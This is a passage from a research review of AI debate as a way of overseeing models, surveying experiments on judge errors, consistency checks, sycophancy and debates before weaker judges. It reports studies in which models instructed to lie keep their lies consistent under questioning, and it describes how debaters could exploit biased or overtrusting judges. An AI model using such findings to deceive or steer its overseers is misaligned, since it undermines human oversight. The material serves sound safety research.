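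### A judge who is never wrong

In Li and colleagues' model, the correct answer to a bottom-level question is by definition whatever the judge says. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice's answer matches what people would conclude if they checked everything, but that conclusion may be false. The combining rule may also be wrong. If the published literature is biased towards positive results, for example, most studies may support a drug that doesn't work. Alice would still pass all three tests, because Bob can only check whether she followed the rule.

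Even occasional random mistakes by the judge would increase the number of debates needed. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims. Over 293 debates, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one, so a supervisor who rejected her answer after a single loss would reject nearly every answer. The supervisor could instead count her losses. If the judge also misses 1% of false sub-claims, an honest Alice would lose about 1% of debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling them apart with 99% confidence would take roughly 1,500 debates instead of 293.

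More debates don't help if the judge makes the same mistakes every time. Charlie Steiner, commenting on prover-estimator debate, imagined human judges who rate any claim as probable if its tone is pleasant and improbable if its tone is unpleasant. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could phrase them to suit this bias. An honest Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or, if he predicted the judge's biased answers, for giving inconsistent probabilities. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He gave the example that people like to believe a new safety method will work, and noted that many organizations plan to have AI systems do safety research.

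Irving offers a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Suppose the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which. Before the debate, Bob commits to a method for selecting up to that fraction of questions, and he can replace the judge's answer to any question it selects. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up under every such set of errors, so the burden is again on her to find one that doesn't depend on a few answers.

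It is hard to say what the fraction refers to. A judge may be wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. A commenter had the opposite worry, that if the fraction covers all possible questions, the few that matter to one debate would be such a small part of it that Bob could overrule the judge on every one and Alice could never win. There is also no obvious way to measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving suggested having larger and more expert teams answer some of them. Another option was to raise the allowance for error until debates stopped producing useful answers and then lower it slightly, but this would base the allowance on how high it can go while debates stay useful, instead of on how often judges are wrong.

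Wrong verdicts may do more damage in training than in a single debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance what will convince the judge and have to learn it from verdicts. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, each wrong label eventually adds about one mistake. The paper constructs debate problems where a learner with a perfect judge would make only *c* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts force it to make a number proportional to *c* × *k*. The debaters never see the correct answers, only whether a particular exchange convinced the judge, so they have little information for correcting a wrong verdict. These are constructed worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less damage on typical questions. Still, a developer whose judges are wrong in 1% of debates can't safely assume that the trained system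 will be wrong about only 1% of answers.

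## Tests of whether inconsistency reveals falsehood in language models

A consistency attack helps a judge only if wrong answers lead to contradictions more often than right ones do. The proofs about cross-examination guarantee this by assuming that an honest debater never changes an answer. But language models sometimes abandon correct answers, and they can repeat a false one every time someone asks. Researchers have measured both behaviors outside debates by questioning models and comparing their answers with an answer key or with each other.

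### Cross-examining a model about facts

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one model question another to find out whether a claim was false. The first model, the examinee, stated a fact, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". The examination then had three stages:

1. The second model, the examiner, wrote questions about the claim, and the examinee answered them one at a time.
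2. The examiner could ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
3. The examiner declared the claim correct or incorrect. If it did neither, the researchers counted that as a rejection.

When questioned, the examinee named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the goddess of marriage and wife of Zeus. The examiner rejected the claim.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four collections. In the results below, ChatGPT played both roles and examined each claim three times. A claim failed if at least two examinations went against it. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

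| Questions | Claims that were wrong | Wrong claims rejected | Rejected claims that were wrong | Right claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 75.8% | 86.6% | About 3% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 80.8% | 84.5% | About 4% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 76.1% | 82.3% | About 14% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 84.0% | 87.0% | About 15% |

Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the wrong claims. Cross-examination was therefore an improvement, but it worked less well on hard questions. A rejection multiplied the odds that a claim was wrong by about 27 on LAMA and by only about 5 on the harder Natural Questions and PopQA. The factor was lower because cross-examination rejected right claims about five times as often on the hard questions, while it rejected wrong claims at similar rates across collections. Since debate is meant for hard questions, the lower figure is the better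 guide. Nearly a fifth of the claims that survived cross-examination on Natural Questions and PopQA were wrong.

These figures don't measure the effect of contradictions alone. The examiner was the same model as the examinee, so it could reject a claim based on information from its own training, without finding a contradiction. Between 9% and 15% of examinations ended without a clear decision, and these counted against the claim.

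Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations to see what went wrong. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given further false answers. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked again, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The examinee had consistently described a cube, so asking whether its answers fit together would not have exposed the mistake.

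The researchers also had models invent false answers on purpose, such as that Steven Spielberg wrote the screenplay for *Smile*. With three examinations per claim, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these answers. Invented answers were probably easier to catch than sincere mistakes because the examinee often knew the right answer and gave it when questioned. But nobody had rewarded the examinee for keeping its answers consistent, as a debater's training would.

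### Contradictions without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models on questions whose answers a supervisor can't check, by looking for answers that break a rule anyone can verify. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves only that at least one of the answers is wrong.

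In one test, GPT-4 gave the probability of an event and, separately, the probability that it would not happen. In 10.9% of 175 pairs, the sum differed from 100% by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-3.5's sums were that far off in 52.6% of pairs. On a harder check, GPT-4 strongly violated Bayes' rule 58.8% of the time. The events had not yet happened, so the test couldn't show how often consistent forecasts were wrong.

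Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, also evaluates positions inconsistently. Its scores range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should leave the score unchanged, but in 0.6% of 200,000 positions the scores differed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but gave Black no chance after that move was played.

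Leela's contradictions are honest mistakes by a superhuman system. They are rare in randomly chosen positions, but an algorithm that searched for them found up to nine times as many large ones. A debate opponent also searches for contradictions, so testing an honest debater on random questions will underestimate how often the opponent finds one.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used questions whose outcomes were known, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p* and its opposite the probability *q*, the violation is

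−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The inconsistency score is zero when *p* and *q*, the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation, add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which the researchers used as their threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss 1 by the same amount but score about 0.057, because errors near certainty are more costly to a bettor. An AI debate could use a similar measure to separate serious contradictions from trivial ones, at least when debaters state probabilities.

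OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on more than half of the pairs. The tested forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate. The correlation between total violations and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For the event-and-opposite check alone, the correlation was 0.60 or more on questions from prediction websites but slightly negative on questions about the news.

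The correlation between consistency and accuracy is across forecasters, so a judge could use it to choose between two models. It doesn't show that an individual forecast is likely to be wrong because it conflicts with another one. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts on related questions to remove conflicts between them. The adjusted forecasts passed the consistency checks used in the adjustment more often, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better at passing other checks. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes several checks perfectly but provides no information about which events are more likely. If a debate judge penalizes only contradictions, debaters can learn to be equally uninformative.

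### Questioning models that have instructions to lie

A direct test would be to question the same model when it is honest and when it is lying, and count the contradictions in each case. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) covers the lying condition. The researchers told models to deceive, asked questions that the models could normally answer correctly, and followed each deceptive answer with one more question. The last column below shows how many of the original lies each model backed up with a second, consistent lie.

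| Model and where the instruction appeared | Deceptive first answers | Deceptive follow-ups | Follow-ups consistent with the first lie | Lies kept up consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, user prompt | 244 | 198 | 173 | 71% |
| o1, system prompt | 383 | 349 | 263 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 | 226 | 198 | 64% |
| o1-preview, user prompt | 178 | 83 | 50 | 28% |
| Gemini, user prompt | 544 | 39 | 23 | 4% |

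After one follow-up question, GPT-4o and o1 kept up about two-thirds of their lies. Gemini lied in nearly all of its first answers but almost always stopped when questioned again. A cross-examiner would therefore have found it easy to expose Gemini's lies and much harder to expose GPT-4o's, although one follow-up question is a mild test. These figures alone don't show how strongly a contradiction indicates a lie, because that also depends on how often honest models contradict themselves.

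People did little better than chance at identifying a lying model in a game that *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime. One copy had to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each copy up to four questions, and neither copy had access to the other's answers. Players picked the liar in 56.6% of 415 games.

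Most players used a simple form of cross-examination, asking both copies nearly the same questions, but this didn't significantly improve their results. Asking more questions didn't clearly help either. Players who asked about specific facts, such as access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the others. The players had no logs to inspect, so they could only compare one story with another.

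The liar's style was more revealing. The liar answered with a question three times as often as the truthful copy, and it hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%. A simple statistical model that used only such features found the liar in 75.6% of games. Candussio and colleagues didn't count contradictions, so their results show that these players failed to benefit from cross-examination but don't show whether the liar stayed consistent.

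Counting lies also requires knowing what a model believes. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to serve as test liars didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. Such a model may be mistaken rather than lying, with no hidden truth for a questioner to draw out. The researchers built 13 test models whose beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning, but still concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

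### Answers that change under pressure

An honest model can also contradict itself because someone disagrees with it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, by objecting to their answers. After an objection, the models went from a right answer to committing to a wrong one about 42% and 43% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time. An opponent could therefore make these models contradict themselves by expressing doubt, which would put honest debaters at a disadvantage.

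Larger models vary more. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 tests on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each test replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of disagreement with no new evidence, and asked for the answer again. A matching test without that line measured how often the answer changed anyway. In those matching tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answers to long arithmetic problems up to 26% of the time.

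Some of the problems were moral questions, and others were arithmetic problems with known answers. In the arithmetic problems, the model had to follow two changing counters and say whether one of them ended above a given number. Two models from the same company reacted in opposite ways:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** mostly corrected itself. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, the pressure made it abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. A mild challenge that proposed no answer produced a difference of 65 points. Pressure often made the model redo the calculation, and it usually ended on the right side when it did.
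- **Claude Haiku 4.5** mostly gave in. It abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, when the user stated the opposite answer. When it wrote out no new calculation, it switched 98% of the time.

A judge who sees Sonnet 4.6 change its answer to such a problem therefore has good reason to think the first answer was wrong. If Haiku 4.5 changes its answer, the first was, if anything, more likely to be right, even though the judge would see the same kind of contradiction in both transcripts.

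How much a model changes its answers also depends on how the challenge is worded. On the moral questions, GPT-5-mini's answers shifted by 38 points when a user stated the opposite view, but by only 5 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. The models that shifted most under one kind of challenge were not the ones that shifted most under the other. Developers would therefore have to measure a model's rate of honest slips with the kinds of challenge that debaters use, rather than measure it once and apply it to every opponent.

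Models are also much easier to sway on questions they answer differently when asked repeatedly. For stated opinions, the gap between these questions and ones they always answered the same way was about 40 points. *Who Flips?* (2026), which challenged correct answers with arguments for wrong ones, similarly suggests that whether a model changes its answer depends partly on how committed it was to that answer. A judge may learn more about a model's uncertainty than about its honesty from a change of answer.

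### Defending an argument against critical questions

In a debate, a model has to defend its reasons as well as repeat its answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They used critical questions, which the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued for common types of argument. Someone who argues from an expert's opinion, for example, should be able to say whether the expert knows the subject.

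Nine models each gave verdicts on 200 difficult moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of argument in each response and adapted the critical questions for that type to the dilemma. The model under test then answered those questions. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored whether its claims were believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. They also scored commitment stability, or whether the model held a steady position throughout.

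Only 2.1% of the scored defenses contradicted or abandoned the original argument, and all 144 of these also failed the test of overall sufficiency. Models much more often weakened a claim by hedging. Most defenses that gave too little reason for a claim neither contradicted nor abandoned the argument, so a judge looking only for contradictions would have missed most of the weak arguments.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest stability score of the nine models, at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.90. But Sonnet 4.6 usually improved its answers when Huang and Zhang challenged its arithmetic, which is a reason not to reward steadiness for its own sake. The tasks were different, and moral dilemmas have no answer key, so its hedging here may or may not have been justified. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish a reasonable qualification from an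 evasion. A judge who treated hedging as a sign of lying, as the results of the festival game might suggest, would be especially hard on Sonnet 4.6.

### Can models follow and score a debate?

Even if contradictions are useful evidence, a judge model has to notice them. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, a dialogue system derived from Mackenzie's DC. The model argued well enough to change some people's minds. At first it questioned nearly every statement its opponents made, so the researchers had to limit its questions and add rules for conceding.

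They then asked four other models to assess 51 debates and compared the assessments with those of five professional annotators. One criterion was whether a debater's reasons were consistent with each other and with the thesis. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the annotators averaged 0.86 across the criteria for reasons and arguments. On the consistency criterion, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was about 0.6, among its best results, while the smaller Phi-3.5's was 0.

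The models' judgments weren't always consistent. They gave points to each argument and separately chose a winner, but on average they chose the debater with more points only 55% of the time. The human annotators did so 73% of the time.

De Wynter and Yuan tested something close to commitment tracking, but they didn't ask the models to list what each speaker was committed to at a given moment. Newer models may also do better, but until someone tests them on commitment tracking itself, it is safer to show the judge the commitment stores.

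Judges may also trust coherence too much. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a language model tried to identify deceptive texts. When it mistook a deceptive text for a truthful one, consistency and coherence were among its most common reasons.

A score based on coherence would build that weakness into the rules. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose ArgRank, an algorithm that rates how reasonable each side in a debate is with a single number. It draws on coherentism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. It calculates the number using the idea of "authority" from network theory, by which an item gains importance from its connections to other items. They also trained a model, DebateGPT, to do well on this score.

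ArgRank has the advantages that it needs no answer key and measures the coherence of a whole position, while an ordinary consistency check compares a few statements. But the false description of an octahedron was perfectly coherent, as is any well-prepared lie. A debater who adds claims that support each other may look stronger without being any closer to the truth. Paleka and colleagues' adjusted forecaster shows that a system can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. It would be safer to use a coherence score to find weak points for the opponent to question than to choose the winner.

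### Consistent falsehoods and honest slips

As models improve, consistent falsehoods may become a larger share of their errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Qwen and Llama models of different sizes the same factual questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

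They then tested a detector that treats disagreement between samples as a sign of error. Given one wrong answer and one right one, it rated the wrong one as more suspicious 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied between samples. For self-consistent errors, this fell to between 36% and 54%, where guessing would score 50%. This is unsurprising, since these errors by definition involve no disagreement. More worryingly, making the models larger didn't remove them.

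Different models seldom shared these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Questioning copies of a debater won't expose a mistake that all the copies make, so an opponent from another model family could be useful. But its disagreement would show only that the two models differ, which is not an internal critique, and the judge would need outside evidence to decide which was right.

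Making debaters write out their work before anyone challenges them may help with honest slips. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems with different planted texts presented as its own earlier answer. When the text gave only a correct result and verdict, pressure made the model abandon that answer 17 to 32 percentage points more often. When the text included every step of the calculation, the increase was only 4 to 6 points.

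Sonnet 4.6 was also less likely to give up a wrong answer when it saw written work with an error in one step than when it saw the wrong result alone. Even so, under two kinds of challenge, it corrected the faulty calculations in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned the correct ones in 6% and 4%, so it was about nine times as likely to change its answer when the written work was wrong. A change of answer was therefore stronger evidence of an error than a rejection was on Cohen and colleagues' hardest questions, but this result comes from one model on 21 sets of arithmetic problems. On new problems, it was no longer clear that written work made the model less likely to abandon correct answers, and when a user stated the opposite answer to Haiku 4.5, the effect reversed.

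## Debates between language models before a weaker judge

Tests that question one model at a time lack an opponent that gains by exposing a mistake and a judge that has to decide what the mistake proves. Since 2024, researchers have run many debates that include both. Strong models usually debate before a weaker one, on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The debaters in these experiments followed instructions to argue well but had not been trained on the judge's verdicts.

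### Hidden stories and open questions

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate the same kind of story questions as Michael and colleagues' human debaters, again before a judge who couldn't read the story. The debates lasted three rounds, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that software had matched to the text. Model judges that saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 54% and debate to 76%. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%.

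Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues increased persuasiveness mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. The same method made consultants more misleading. This fits Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the debater refuting it can quote a text.

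Neither debater had the burden of proof. The judge had to pick one of two answers, so a debater who proved nothing could still win against a worse opponent. The decisive evidence came from the story, so these debates were mostly contests between external critiques. When human judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct. An opponent limited to internal critique might find nothing wrong with such a story.

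In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried debate on nine sets of questions. In six of them, which included math, logic, science and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made Gemma 7B less accurate. Much of the benefit in the story debates therefore probably came from the debaters finding passages that the judge couldn't look up.

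Kenton and colleagues also tested a version called open debate, in which one debater defended its own answer and the other had to oppose it. Compared with judges who heard only a consultant arguing for its own answer, judges of these debates caught many more wrong answers but were somewhat less accurate when the chosen answer was right. A critic who has to object to everything will sometimes persuade the judge to reject a correct answer, which is a reason to let the critic agree.

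### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether the proposer's solution is right. After the proposer writes a solution, the critic gives its verdict and reasons. The two then debate for two rounds, writing simultaneously in each, before the judge accepts or rejects the solution. In the consultancy condition, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

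The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to produce a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid if it matched the answer exactly. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the tests or the answer.

Their main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. For each group, it combines the share of solutions the judge identified with the share of those identifications that were correct, then averages the two groups' scores. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong solution. In the table, one point means 0.01. The last column shows the share of transcripts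 with correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
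| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than in consultancy and rejected about as many right ones. The critic made the judge more selective, whereas the opponent in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which had to disagree, made the judge more skeptical of right and wrong answers alike. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the critic's freedom to agree may not fully explain the difference.

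The critic's agreement was useful too. When Opus 4.5 judged solutions without any speeches, it rejected many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.5 points. With the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's opening cut acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 points and barely changed acceptance of correct ones.

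A successful objection to a program typically gave an input that would make it fail. This is an external critique, because the judge can trace the program on that input without relying on the proposer's claims. In the puzzles, critics proposed a different rule or pointed to an inconsistency in the grid, which could be external or internal. A conflict between the grid and the puzzle's examples shows that the solution is wrong, while a conflict with the proposer's own explanation may only mean that the explanation is wrong. Elasky and colleagues did not count the two separately.

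Later speeches made almost no difference to the verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one. Consistency attacks often depend on drawing out a second statement that conflicts with the first. If the verdict is settled after one critique, contradictions that emerge later can't have changed many verdicts. But these debaters couldn't question separate copies of each other and had not been rewarded for extracting damaging admissions, so long debates may still be useful under other rules.

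A second consultant was not an effective substitute for a critic. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues showed the judge two consultants who each independently wrote and defended a solution. Compared with a single consultant, this made no significant difference in the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the smaller one.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Debate helped in three of the five pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, and they explain the difference by two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge also has to treat the critic's statement as a claim to check, instead of reporting it as a witness's opinion. Both conditions held in the three pairings, and neither held in the other two.

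Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the pairings where debate failed, so that advantage isn't enough for debate to work. On the code problems, gpt-oss-120B recognized wrong solutions slightly less well overall than its judge did, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so neither could help its judge much.

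The researchers tested fairly directly whether debate needs a critic better than the judge. They kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing and replaced the judge with the model that had debated. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.83 in debate. Debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could already notice most of the critic's points on its own.

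The claim that the judge has to check has weaker support, because no pairing combined a better critic with a judge that failed to check. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge checked in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 31% with one, but it did about as well in both cases. It may have replaced its own opinion with an equally good one from the critic. Debate was unlikely to help that judge much, however carefully it checked. To separate the two conditions, an experiment would have to keep the critic fixed and change only how the judge treats it.

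A judge can check often and still miss the critic's mistakes. In a follow-up analysis of the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop was inevitable because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but the researchers came to suspect that judges were often just following a better-informed critic. Following the critic works while it is trying to be accurate. If training rewarded the critic for winning, the judge would need to evaluate the objection on its merits.

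So far, the critics have mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and have seldom invented faults, whereas a critic who doubts everything would be expected to do the opposite. Because these critics could agree without penalty and gained nothing by winning, the experiment could not test whether a burden of production (a duty to offer some evidence for each objection) would restrain a critic rewarded for winning.

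### Does the measure favor debate?

In an online discussion of the results, one researcher objected that macro-F1 might make debate look better than it is. Judges in consultancy tend to accept most solutions, and macro-F1 penalizes that habit even when the judge can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. If half of all solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.5, while one that accepts 90% of them at random gets about 0.4.

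The objection is correct about the measure, but it doesn't explain the results. To answer it, the research team calculated how well random judges would do on the code problems if they accepted solutions at the same rates as the real judges of the larger Qwen pairing. The random judge had a macro-F1 of 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a gap of about one point, while the gap between the real judges was 14 points.

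The team also measured Youden's *J*, the share of right solutions a judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. A judge that guesses at random averages zero, however often it accepts. By this measure, debate's advantage remained significant in the same three pairings. Ordinary accuracy rose too, by 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing and by about 11 for each of the two puzzle pairings.

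The same critic objected more fundamentally that a critic model with no reason to disagree is closer to an assistant that helps grade the answer than to a debater. The team agreed that its debates were not adversarial. For future training, it proposed zero-sum rewards when the debaters disagree and a penalty for both when they agree on a wrong answer. Unlike the usual zero-sum game, this would give the critic model a share of the burden of proof, because it would lose along with the proposer if it approved a bad solution.

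When the team added competition math problems, debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairings. But the gpt-oss gain disappears when the baseline is a judge who sees the solution with no speeches. Macro-F1 was 0.682 in consultancy, 0.746 in debate and 0.750 with no speeches. Here, adding a critic mostly undid the harm from hearing the proposer defend its solution.

### When a few fact checks do harm

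A small experiment in 2026 found that a few look-ups can make a judge's verdicts worse, even though external critique should work better if the judge can look facts up. The experimenter described three fictional continents and wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a description and debated, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask a model that had it whether the text supported a particular claim. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

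| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

The table gives the share of debates the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 judgments, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. The stronger judge's error rate more than quadrupled with a single check.

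Most of the stronger judge's new mistakes came from bad answers to its questions. In one debate, an honest debater said that an organization had paid a penalty without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The checking model answered "no", and the judge concluded that the honest debater had made a false claim. A more careful checker could fix this, though real fact checks often involve statements that are broadly true but slightly overstated.

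The weaker judge usually made a different mistake. It confirmed that something the dishonest debater had said was true and concluded that the debater's whole argument was better, even though the fact was irrelevant. Human judges made the reverse mistake in one of the story debates, where an honest debater lost because of an error about hidden emeralds, though the error had little bearing on the answer. In both cases, judges used one checked statement to decide whether to trust a debater.

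Neither debater had a heavier burden in this experiment, and the judge decided what to check. That may have been part of the problem, because the debaters knew the text and could probably have picked a more important claim for the judge to look up. A judge could let each debater name the claim it most wants checked and explain what the result would prove, but the experiment didn't try this. The experiment also had no judges who saw only the two answers, so the low error rate without checks may partly reflect how plausible the right answers looked.

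### Letting the debaters change their minds

Irving and colleagues' debaters lose if they switch answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared a similar rule with a procedure that allows switching. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the other condition, the models were told to find the truth together. On each turn they identified the crux, meaning the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either kept their answer or adopted the other model's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns.

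The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which answered about 20% of the questions correctly on their own. On average, they were right 62.1% of the time after a collaborative discussion, 57.0% after reading two arguments written independently, and 49.2% after a debate. Exactly one of the two stronger models was right at the start, so picking one of their answers at random would have been right 50% of the time, about as often as judging after a debate.

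The judge had almost no part in collaboration's better result, which makes that result weaker evidence against debate than it appears. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of discussions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Once one model had given in, the other no longer had a burden of proof to meet. A judge that ignored the discussions and always sided with Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o, and with Kimi K2 Thinking against GLM-4.6, would have been right 64.6% of the time. Collaboration was about 3 percentage points more accurate than that policy in the Kimi pairing and about 8 points less accurate in the Claude pairing.

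Free retraction helped the models correct errors but also let them abandon right answers. GPT-4o switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 50% of its recorded moves and from the right answer to a wrong one in 36%. It kept a right answer in only 6%. When both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, neither model objects and the weak judge accepts the mistake.

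Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to be accurate, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both debate and collaboration. Debate's rules are mainly meant to handle dishonest models. In a collaborative discussion, a dishonest model could offer a misleading crux or refuse to change its position until the other model gave in, without penalty. The advantage of collaboration also depended on how weak the judge was. With the stronger judges tested, debate did better than collaboration by about 3 points in the GPT-4o and Claude pairing.

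The experiment is still the closest anyone has come to testing a retraction rule on debating models. It doesn't settle the question because the models in the two conditions had different goals as well as different rules about switching answers. An experiment to isolate the effect of retraction would keep both models trying to win, and compare debates where switching answers means an automatic loss with debates where it carries a smaller penalty.

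Agreement among judges can also mislead. In part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. The researchers told some copies to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. Requiring a panel to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven made up of different models. A supervisor who wants several judges would do better to let them vote separately, or at least to use different models.

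### Arguing for what one doesn't believe

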